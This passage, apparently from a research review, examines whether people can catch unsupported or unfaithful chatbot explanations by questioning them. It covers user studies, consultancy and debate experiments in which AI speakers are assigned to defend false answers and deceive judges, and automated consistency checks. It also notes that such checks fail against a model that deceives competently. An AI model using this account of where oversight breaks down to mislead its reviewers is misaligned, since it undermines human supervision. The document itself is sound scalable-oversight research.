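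Prediction is therefore a good test of whether an explanation is a useful guide to what a model will do, but an incomplete test of whether it gives the real reasons, especially reasons that rarely affect the outcome. Suppose an AI screening tool's stated criterion is management experience. It decides 97 of 100 cases on that basis but rejects the other three applicants because of a gap in their employment. A reader who believed the explanation could predict 97 of the decisions correctly and would be wrong only about those three.

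## Experiments in which people question the AI

Readers in those experiments judged a fixed text and couldn't ask the AI about it. Fewer experiments let people talk to an AI before deciding whether to believe it. Most of these measure whether people reach the right answer, so they are better evidence on whether questioning exposes unsupported explanations than on whether it exposes unfaithful ones.

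### Doing worse than copying the AI

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from early 2023 that is now long outdated. Each person got four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first guessed on their own, then questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question and weren't allowed to look anything up elsewhere.

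The researchers asked the AI each question beforehand, then gave each participant four questions, exactly three of which the AI had answered correctly when asked directly. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time, but not always. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after the conversation. The AI's direct answers scored 75%, so participants would have scored higher by always copying them.

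The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how well participants separated right answers from wrong ones.

| AI's direct answer | Cases | Participant ended up agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 576 | about 82% |
| Wrong | 192 | about 63% |

That is a discrimination of about 20 points. Participants' own knowledge would have given them about 10 points without any conversation, because someone who is right 55% of the time will agree with 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Talking to the AI therefore seems to have added about 10 points. It is unclear how much of that came from asking questions, because no group read an explanation without being able to reply.

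Participants rejected 72 of the AI's wrong answers but also about 100 of its right ones, so they got fewer answers right than the AI did. At these rates, questioning the AI produces more right answers than copying it only if the AI is right less than about two-thirds of the time. As models improve, reviewers will have to get better at questioning to match someone who accepts every answer. Questioning a more accurate AI can still be better than copying it if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug interaction.

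The conversations made participants more confident in the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. On average, the odds they gave to the answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and about 2.2 when it was wrong.

Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments by the AI, one for each answer. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, so reading the arguments had no significant overall benefit. In an exploratory analysis, though, the group that read both arguments did better on the questions the AI had got wrong. Telling people about a bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

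### What the successful questioners did

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer even though the AI's direct answer had been wrong.

| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several probes, or both | 40 |
| The AI supported the right answer this time and stuck to it | 20 |
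| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant apparently meant to give the other answer | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer or used an outside source | 2 |

So probing visibly helped in 40 of the 192 cases in which the AI's direct answer was wrong, or about one in five.

The instructions had suggested that participants could ask for particular facts before asking for help with the whole question, or ask for detailed reasoning. They could also turn each possible answer into a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to keep the model from fitting later answers to earlier ones. The man with the sore knee could use this last technique by asking in one chat whether it is true that ibuprofen interferes with lisinopril, and in a fresh chat whether it is true that the two don't affect each other. If he gets a yes both times, he can tell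 without knowing any pharmacology that he can't rely on the chatbot for this question.

A contradiction was more informative in this experiment than it would be in ordinary use. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who stopped believing one was left with the other. A user who asks a chatbot an open question and catches it in a contradiction learns only that something is wrong.

The researchers examined the conversations that saved people from the AI's mistakes, but they report no similar reading of the hundred or so in which people gave up a right answer. Some of those people may have used the same techniques and found a contradiction in a minor detail, or misunderstood a correct reply. Without an analysis of those conversations, we don't know whether the techniques usually lead to success.

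The 20 cases in which the AI gave a better answer are hard to interpret, partly because the paper is unclear about which model produced the direct answers. It attributes the 75% score to GPT-4 in one place but describes the wrong direct answers as GPT-3.5's in another. People also rarely pass on a question exactly as written, and their wording can change the answer. A related study, *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), found that a model's accuracy on test questions didn't predict how accurately people answered them with its help.

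To decide on bonuses, Recchia and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversations, told it to imitate the person's strategy, and gave it 72 new questions. GPT-3.5 normally scored 75% on these, but it scored 84.9% with one participant's conversations as a guide. Those conversations were unusually long, and they think the length itself helped by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider. If so, this participant was good at getting the AI to check its own work, which is a different skill from judging that work. Newer models that write a long reasoning trace by default may already get much of this benefit.

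The researchers also warn that hunting for contradictions won't expose a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another, or one that deceives competently.

### When longer conversations go with worse answers

The suggested techniques came from Bowman and colleagues (2022). In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, they reported that people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had contributed to this. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on the factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were significantly less likely to answer correctly. Data from a replication showed the same pattern.

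They propose that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Even if participants couldn't judge explanations at all, this strategy could do better than either the model or the person alone, as long as each could answer some questions that the other couldn't.

The reanalysis doesn't show that extra questions did harm. People probably keep asking when a question is hard or the first reply looks doubtful, and they would do worse on those questions anyway. To measure the effect of extra questions, researchers would have to decide at random who can ask them. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, short conversations were no more successful than long ones.

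### Supplying the questions

Perhaps non-experts do badly because they don't know what to ask. Recchia and colleagues' second experiment bears on this, although its participants searched the web instead of questioning the AI. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to each judge 48 answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The topics were much the same as before, and 75% of the answers were right. Participants read the AI's argument for its answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its claims.

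In one item, GPT-4 had to choose between two Lojban translations of "I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word. Its list sensibly started with the exact meanings of those two words, but went on to less useful matters, such as whether Lojban has idioms that might affect the translation.

People with the list of suggested questions got 73% right and people without it got 74%, and neither group beat the AI. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to steer a non-expert's research in a useful direction, so better questions might still help.

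More worryingly, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A long explanation can contain many true claims even when its conclusion is false, and each claim a reader confirms may make the whole seem more reliable. Someone who questions a chatbot can become wrongly confident in the same way, by asking about the parts that happen to be right.

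A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any answer from the AI, and they also averaged 73%. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. But two others scored 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to show that researching a question before seeing the AI's answer works better.

### Follow-up prompts and the value of sources

Before their controlled experiment, Kim and colleagues ran a think-aloud study in which people chose what to ask the AI. In June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to answer three questions: one on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. Half had technical knowledge of language models, but nobody knew the answers beforehand. They could send as many messages as they wanted and open any links ChatGPT gave, but they couldn't search the web themselves.

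Participants ended up agreeing with 33 of the 34 answers that ChatGPT got right at the first attempt, and with 9 of the 13 that it got wrong. They then went through the same questions again with a list of suggested follow-up prompts. Some prompts asked for another kind of explanation, such as a step-by-step one, and others asked for sources or for how confident ChatGPT was. The list also had prompts that challenged the answer, including one that asked ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong.

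In the second round, participants gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. The other three went from wrong to right, but in two of these ChatGPT had switched to the right answer. Confidence changed more often, rising in 19 cases and falling in 8. Some participants felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, but repetition is weak evidence if ChatGPT repeats false answers almost as reliably as true ones.

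Asking for sources seems to have helped most. ChatGPT seldom offered any unless asked, and participants asked more often once they had seen the list, so the number of cases with sources rose from 17 to 30. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of these they had checked a source. One participant had accepted a calculation about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, but realised after checking the sources that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size of board.

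In the other four cases, people reached the right answer by questioning alone, for instance by asking about the same information several times. One of the study's questions was whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. A participant noticed the discrepancy, spent three more rounds verifying individual pieces of information, and reached the right answer.

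This participant had split the problem into facts that were easier to check one at a time, much as the successful questioners in the GPT-3.5 experiment did. Participants checked sources in 30 cases but still accepted a wrong answer in 4 of them. The study is also very small, and everyone did the second round after the first, so people had already committed to an answer before they saw the prompts. Kim and colleagues present the numbers only as context.

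### The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth may explain why confidence can rise while accuracy doesn't. People with this illusion believe they understand something better than they do, until they are asked to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named it in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), in which they asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing out, step by step, how a device worked, people rated their understanding lower.

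Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same effect with AI in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* They gave people without technical training explanations showing how much each fact had counted towards an individual prediction. In a supervised study of 40 people and an online study of 107, participants felt they understood the system less well after the researchers tested their understanding.

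Questioning a chatbot may do little to correct a person's illusion of understanding, because the person hears explanations without having to give any. If Rozenblit and Keil's result carries over, reviewers might learn more about the limits of their understanding by restating the AI's reasoning in their own words before accepting it. This is an inference from research on everyday objects such as zips and toilets. Restating would also reveal gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, not necessarily flaws in the AI's reasoning.

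### Conversations about loan decisions

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) use the illusion to explain the results of an experiment in which people could discuss an AI's advice. They asked 306 people to judge whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw the prediction of an AI program that was right 70% of the time, and then made a final decision.

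One group saw only the prediction. Another could click through a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which facts most affected the prediction and the smallest change to the application that would reverse it. A third group got these explanations from a scripted chatbot by choosing questions from a menu. The fourth group used a scripted chatbot that also steered them towards the facts behind their own first decision. The fifth group typed whatever they liked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which looked up the relevant explanation and put it into words.

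He and colleagues published each group's average accuracy, *A*, and the share of its final decisions that agreed with the AI, *G*. Since the AI was right 70% of the time, people accepted (*A* + *G* − 0.3) / 1.4 of its right advice and (*G* − *A* + 0.3) / 0.6 of its wrong advice. The acceptance rates below come from these formulas and could be off by a percentage point or two because of rounding.

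| What people used | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 76% | 70% | +6 points | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 85% | +1 point | 34 min |
| Scripted chatbot | 90% | 87% | +3 points | 52 min |
| Scripted chatbot with steering | 85% | 85% | 0 points | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 87% | 93% | −6 points | 62 min |

People who chatted with GPT-4 took almost three times as long as people who saw only the prediction, and accepted nearly all of the AI's mistakes. The researchers measured over-reliance by how often participants who had first made the right decision kept it after the AI gave wrong advice. People who saw only the prediction did so 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for those using the dashboard, 23% for the basic scripted chatbot and 11% for the GPT-4 chatbot.

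The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this measure than the dashboard group, but the researchers report no significant difference between the GPT-4 chatbot and the scripted ones. They also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that they had not preregistered. The claim that freer conversation makes over-reliance worse therefore needs replication. The evidence that it failed to help is stronger, because GPT-4 users were no more accurate than the other participants.

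Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between people who used the dashboard and people who used the two scripted chatbots. This result doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that people who used the conversational version understood the AI better and trusted it more than dashboard users did. People who used the dashboard or either chatbot did find the AI more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its predictions.

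The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations on the one objective test of understanding. This test compares the three facts that participants listed as most important with an estimate of how much each fact counted in the program's prediction, so it comes closer to measuring faithfulness than the rest of the study. But participants were listing the facts behind their own decisions, so a person who understood that the program relied on credit history, and thought it was wrong to do so, would get a low score.

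He and colleagues suggest that the conversations created an illusion of explanatory depth. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't measure the illusion, for example by asking people to explain the program's reasoning and then rate their understanding again. People may simply have deferred to a fluent and helpful chatbot, which would fit the results about as well.

Follow-up questions can improve people's understanding of an explanation when the answers are good. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), people read fixed explanations of machine-learning models' decisions and then discussed them with an expert. Afterward, they reported understanding the explanations better, trusted them more, and were better at picking out the most accurate of three models. The expert was human and could presumably tell what someone had misunderstood, so the study leaves open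 whether a chatbot's replies would also improve understanding.

### What keeps people from asking

Most of these researchers told people to explore the explanations, but ordinary users have to decide for themselves whether to ask anything. Kim and colleagues' larger experiment suggests that a ready-made explanation makes them less inclined to ask.

Questions from the AI seem to have a similar effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people planning tasks such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a group dinner, each with three fixed requirements. Half the participants got a recommendation straight away. The AI first asked the other half two clarifying questions about their preferences, then made a recommendation that fit their answers. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke one of the requirements. For example, the AI might ask whether the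 user wanted to fit the lock themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week. Participants needed no expertise to spot this because the requirements stayed on the screen.

| | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
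| Recommendations followed by a written request | 54% | 40% |
| Planted error named (faulty recommendations only) | 38% | 30% |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Clarifying questions made people more accepting in general but no worse at telling sound recommendations from faulty ones, with discrimination at 22 points without the questions and 24 with them. Some of the fall in written requests is harmless, because people had less need to ask for a better-suited plan. The fall in how often people named the planted error could be due to chance.

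Stronger evidence comes from within the group that answered clarifying questions. People named 37% of errors in parts of the plan that the AI hadn't asked about, but only 23% in parts that it had, a significant difference. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their experiment can't separate. Answering questions about a part of the task may have made it feel settled, or the advice may have seemed right because it matched what the person had just said. Participants who answered the questions also felt less need to double-check, although they reported no significant change in trust.

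Participants asked the AI to check a requirement for only about 3% of recommendations in each group, even though 143 of the 180 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. The AI never replied to these requests, so participants may have written fewer of them than they would in real use.

Factual errors are probably even harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement but only one identified a claim that contradicted its source, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main study.

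Many people don't check a chatbot's answers even when a search engine is one click away. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have replaced. Three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, open a page of Google results, or use any other tool, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

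Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on habit. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, while 63 never visited any. Most often, people sent the chatbot no messages. Whether its answer was wrong made no significant difference to whether they questioned it or looked elsewhere. This is a basic obstacle to probing, because even a good question can't expose an error if nobody thinks to ask it.

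People with more trust in chatbots were more likely to question the one they were using and less likely to consult other sources. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more often if it used emojis and warm language, although the effect on their accuracy wasn't significant.

Sending the chatbot more messages was associated with higher accuracy overall. When Yazan and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, the association was about as strong but no longer significant, perhaps because they had half as much data. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have corrected itself, since it could search the web during the conversation. Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which search results were misleading.

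### Questioning compared with reading

Recchia, Kim, Yazan and their colleagues all let people question an AI, but none had a comparison group that read the same explanations and couldn't reply. The closest to such a group is the people who used a dashboard in the experiment by He and colleagues. The dashboard offered the same explanations as the scripted chatbots, and its users did about as well as the chatbot users in less time. But dashboard users could still choose which explanations to open, and the explanations described a separate program's prediction, whereas people who question a chatbot are usually asking about its own answer.

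A fairer test would give each reader the transcript of someone else's conversation, so that both people saw the same text but only one had chosen the questions. Hao and colleagues planted a known cause for the AI's answer, but none of the experiments on questioning described here did, so they can't show whether a non-expert's questions would uncover a reason the AI left out.

Recchia and colleagues mention one study that compared questioning an AI with only reading its argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found little difference between the two, but they had told the AI which answer to defend.

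## Experiments with an AI assigned to argue for an answer

Researchers can also assign an AI an answer to defend, whether right or wrong. In consultancy, one informed party, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, and a less informed judge asks questions before deciding whether the answer is right. In debate, a second informed party argues for the opposite answer. Both designs come from research on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. That research mostly uses consultancy as a baseline for debate, but consultancy more closely resembles a reviewer questioning a chatbot.

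The consultant normally defends the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. With this split, judges with accuracy *A* have a discrimination of 2*A* − 1. Accuracy of 74%, for example, means that judges accepted right answers 48 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

These experiments measure whether judges can recognise support for an answer, but they can't test whether the consultant's explanation is faithful, since the real reason for its position is always that somebody assigned it.

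### How an assigned position differs from an honest mistake

A model that has made a mistake may back down when a reviewer challenges it, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did on the counter problems. A consultant is told to convince the judge, so it may leave out inconvenient evidence and refuse to give way. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that their models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. They rewrote the instructions to make this rarer, so judges less often got a clue that ordinary chatbot users sometimes get.

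*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains why such an uncooperative speaker is worth studying. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that only sound true. A consultant arguing for a wrong answer represents the worst result of that training.

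An assigned falsehood may sometimes be easier to catch than a mistake, though. A model may argue badly for an answer it would otherwise reject, but it can defend its own mistake just as it would defend a correct answer.

### Questions about stories the judge hasn't read

Michael and colleagues ran the first clear comparison of the two designs with human judges. The judges answered two-choice questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The speakers had the full story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge could also write questions or comments. The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, took turns as speakers and judges. In some sessions GPT-4, a 2023 model now long outdated, replaced the human speakers.

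| Speakers | Judges' accuracy, consultancy | Judges' accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 74% (96 sessions) | 84% (154 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 80% (76 sessions) | 78% (87 sessions) |

The 10-point advantage of debate between humans was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing.

Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer (87%) than when it defended a right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could be sure of the answer once they caught the model in a clumsy lie, but were left with some doubt when the consultant was honest. Questioning therefore seems to work quite well against a poor liar, but it may work less well if models get better at lying.

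In 52% of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong judgement, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Some judges did get it through careful questioning, but they had to draw it out themselves because no one else in the conversation would raise it.

The judges were also too sure of themselves. Michael and colleagues scored each judgement as

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

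where *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Saying 50% at the start scores −1. Putting 95% on the right answer scores −0.07 before the penalty, but putting 95% on the wrong one scores −4.3. Judges averaged −1.24 in human consultancies, worse than if they had said 50% and gone home. The penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of that, and most of the rest comes from confident mistakes. In human debates they averaged −0.89.

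The comparison has weaknesses. Michael and colleagues added consultancy and the GPT-4 speakers partway through the project, so the sessions differ in date and participants. Six of the 19 participants were on the research team. The judges were non-experts only in that they hadn't read the story, and most of them had far more practice at picking arguments apart than, say, a man asking an AI about his sore knee.

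### AI speakers and the value of quotations

Khan and colleagues used the same kind of story questions, with GPT-4-Turbo, another outdated model, as the speaker. Their 21 judges had passed a training and selection phase and practised for weeks. Judges were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. In this experiment, debate did help when the speakers were AIs, perhaps because the researchers generated 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive.

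In interactive consultancy, the human judge questioned the consultant. In static consultancy, the human judge read a transcript of GPT-4-Turbo questioning the consultant. Accuracy differed little between the two forms. Since both groups saw the consultant's replies to probing questions, this is evidence that it doesn't matter much who asks the questions, but it doesn't show that asking them is useless.

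The debates are a cleaner test because nobody questioned the speakers in the static form. Judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as judges who read a debate without questions. The judges' questions may have added little because an opponent was already challenging each argument.

Khan and colleagues also ran many sessions with AI judges. When the researchers lengthened consultancies to as many as six rounds, the judges became more accurate because consultants defending wrong answers became less convincing. This is among the more encouraging results for persistent questioning, though no human asked the questions. However, choosing more persuasive arguments for the consultants made the judges less accurate, even though doing the same in debates made them more accurate.

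Much of the benefit in these experiments may come from the verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, was most accurate when speakers could only quote. Letting them argue as well lowered its accuracy, and letting them only argue lowered it further. Khan and colleagues expect that without verified quotations, a speaker with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

### Claims about science and technology

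In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments without the quotations. The speaker was Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model that newer ones have replaced. Across five experiments, 507 people recruited online each judged a pair of opposing statements on a topic such as nuclear fusion or mirror-image molecules. They picked a statement and rated their confidence, then went through three rounds of consultancy or debate with at most 100 words per turn, and picked again. They were told not to look anything up.

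The people in the consultancy group probably wrote their own questions, which matters here. Carro and colleagues describe the judge's role as asking questions, and they ran the human consultancies on a chat platform. But they never state outright that participants wrote the questions, and the instructions for asking questions in their appendix are for AI judges.

Accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy and rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. Only the rise was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028, adjusted for the number of tests). But the debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more errors to correct. Converting the published percentages back into numbers of people allows a fairer comparison. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it with others, so the last column includes them.

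| | Consultancy | Debate | All three debate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 80 | 92 | 324 |
| Right before | 51% | 41% | 48% |
| Right after | 49% | 58% | 59% |
| Began right, switched to wrong | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Began wrong, switched to right | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

The low starting accuracy explains only part of the rise. A quarter of the debate group switched answers. If they had switched regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would have risen from 41% to 46%, but it rose to 58%. The larger pool started close to 50% and still gained 10 points.

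Debate's advantage over consultancy was that it rarely talked people out of a right answer. It was no better at correcting people who began with the wrong one. After consultancy, people switched answers about equally often whether they had been right or wrong, as you would expect if they moved towards whatever the consultant defended. If half the consultants defended the right answer, accuracy of 48.75% means a discrimination of about −2.5 points, compared with 56 points in the experiment by Khan and colleagues.

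The missing quotations could plausibly explain this large gap, but so could differences in how the judges were selected and prepared. Khan and colleagues' judges had passed a selection process and practised for weeks, while these people each judged in one short session.

I would also be careful with the claim that debate beat consultancy. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of this claim for human judges. Accuracy after debate was 10 points higher in the larger pool, but the consultancy group had only 80 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −2 to 22 points. They report assigning people to subtopics at random, but don't report random assignment to consultancy or debate. They also wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists verify them. For example, they count it as true that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it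 is true depends a good deal on what counts as an organ.

### Confidence and votes

People who questioned the consultant became more confident but no more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate group. People who questioned GPT-3.5 or discussed loan decisions with a chatbot were similarly ready to be convinced, although neither system had instructions to defend a falsehood.

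After a debate, more confident judgements were somewhat more likely to be right. In a pooled analysis by Carro and colleagues, 61% of all judgements were right, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern, but with higher accuracy. After reading a debate, people were right in 94% of the judgements they made with at least 75% confidence.

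Carro and colleagues also combined judges' votes by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and counting each group's majority vote. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident voters raised the second figure to 65%. Simple arithmetic gives about the same result. If three people judge independently and each has a probability *p* of being right, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which is 63% when *p* is 59%.

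Discussing the debate in small groups didn't have the same effect. Among 127 people who did so, accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### What an opponent knows that a questioner doesn't

One of the debates that Carro and colleagues print is about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One debater argues that the government only funded exploratory research and gave up, since nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The other points out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973.

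If a consultant had made the first argument alone, a judge who had never heard of Concorde would have had no reason to ask about it. The judge could have asked whether any supersonic airliner was flying at the time, but the consultant's instructions didn't allow it to assume that supersonic aircraft existed. An opponent supplies the name and date without being asked. A non-expert who is willing to ask questions still lacks the knowledge an opponent uses to find weaknesses in the other side's argument.

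The error analysis by Michael and colleagues fits this account. In debates, the judge no longer had to extract the evidence, and the most common problem became the honest debater's failure to use it well (46% of the mistakes). Carro and colleagues report that Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The problem of obfuscated arguments shows that an opponent helps little if they can't find the flaw either.

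A chatbot user can partly reproduce a debate by asking for the best case against an answer. This gives the user arguments on both sides, but neither side has to respond to the other. The user also has to notice if the chatbot makes a weaker case than it could.

### Where debate has failed

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) ran the early experiments with human debaters and judges on the same kind of reading questions, using debates of one or two turns. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy. The later experiments that succeeded allowed more rounds, and in Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who got a debate wrong had often stopped after one round. The length of the debates may therefore partly explain the different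 results, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

Kenton and colleagues used AI models in every role. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, argued, and models of equal or lesser ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on all nine sets of questions, but they warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant defends a wrong answer half the time. A judge who answers alone is a more demanding baseline. Debate beat it when the speakers had a text that the judge couldn't see, but helped only a little or not at all when speakers and judge had the same information, as with mathematics or logic problems.

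The AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested didn't reliably benefit from reading debates either. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%. Some of the small models seem to have responded more to the order of the arguments than to their content. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second.

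These failures make AI judges an unreliable substitute for human judges in this kind of research, which also weakens the encouraging result about longer questioning. They aren't direct evidence that people would fail too, because the larger AI judges already knew most of the answers and so had little to gain, and people in the same study did improve.

### From two answers to one explanation

These judges, like the people who questioned GPT-3.5, could settle on one answer by ruling out the other. Someone reading a chatbot's explanation has only one answer to assess. If the man who asked about ibuprofen finds the explanation weak, he still doesn't know whether to take the tablets.

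Judges in consultancy also had good reason to be suspicious, because the speaker was as likely to be arguing for the wrong answer as the right one. Most people don't approach a chatbot with that suspicion. Even high accuracy in choosing answers doesn't show that the judges could identify which reasons were unsupported.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a version closer to ordinary use, which they call open consultancy. The consultant chose its own answer and then argued for it, so its wrong answers were mostly honest mistakes. The AI judges found the consultant equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the chosen answer, the judges accepted right answers somewhat less often and wrong answers much less often.

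## Automated tests for ungrounded explanations

Automated tests check an explanation against sources such as the model's other answers or the rules that decided a case. They don't all test the same thing, and non-experts can copy some more easily than others.

| Method | What it compares | What it tests | What a non-expert can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic follow-up questions | The explanation and the model's later answers | Support, weakly | Ask similar questions in a new chat |
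| Repeated sampling | Several answers to the same question | Stability of the answer | Ask again in several new chats |
| Changing the reasoning trace | Answers before and after the change | Faithfulness | Almost nothing on commercial chatbots |
| Changing the question | The facts that alter the answer and the facts the explanation cites | Faithfulness | Change one fact and ask again |
| AI judge | The explanation and the facts of the case | Depends on the question put to the judge | Show both to another model |
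| Step checker | Each step and what the checker knows | Support | Ask another model for the first faulty step |

### Automatic follow-up questions

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that questions a model about its explanation and looks for contradictions. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while a Sikh guest hands out flyers about a cause. Asked who is giving, the model wrote that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, and then chose the Sikh guest.

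The program breaks the question and the explanation into short claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object ("Sikh person, was, giving information"). It then looks for claims that connect one of the possible answers with a reason. In this example, the Sikh guest is handing out flyers in the question and giving information in the explanation. A language model turns this pair into a yes-or-no question about whether the two are equivalent. The expected answer is yes, because the explanation depends on it. If the model under test answers no, the program has found a contradiction.

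In the same example, the model's choice doesn't follow from its explanation. An attentive reader could see that without help, but Villa and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't detect this kind of mismatch.

Annotators evaluated the follow-up questions, not the contradictions that the questions exposed. The questions were based on 20 explanations by Flan-UL2, an outdated 2023 model. With the best version of the program, 45% of attempts produced a clear yes-or-no question that could reveal a contradiction and had the right expected answer. Another 30% produced no usable question. When a language model wrote the questions directly, the best version succeeded 38% of the time. The 45% and 38% come from 40 and 60 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 45% is also the best result from 18 combinations of settings tried on the same 20 explanations, so it is probably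 too high.

Villa and colleagues say that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, but a non-expert can still look for contradictions by asking the true-or-false questions that Recchia and colleagues suggested to their participants.

### Repeated sampling

Another way to look for unreliable answers is to ask the same question many times. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used a measure called semantic entropy, which groups a model's answers by meaning and calculates how widely they are spread. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

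*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

Suppose a program asks ten times whether the man on lisinopril can take ibuprofen every day. "Avoid it" and "best not to" go in the same group. If all ten answers advise against it, *H* is 0. If eight advise against it and two approve, *H* is 0.72, and an even split gives 1. A high value suggests that the model is close to guessing. (Farquhar and colleagues call such arbitrary wrong answers confabulations, which is a different use of the word from an untrue account of one's reasons.)

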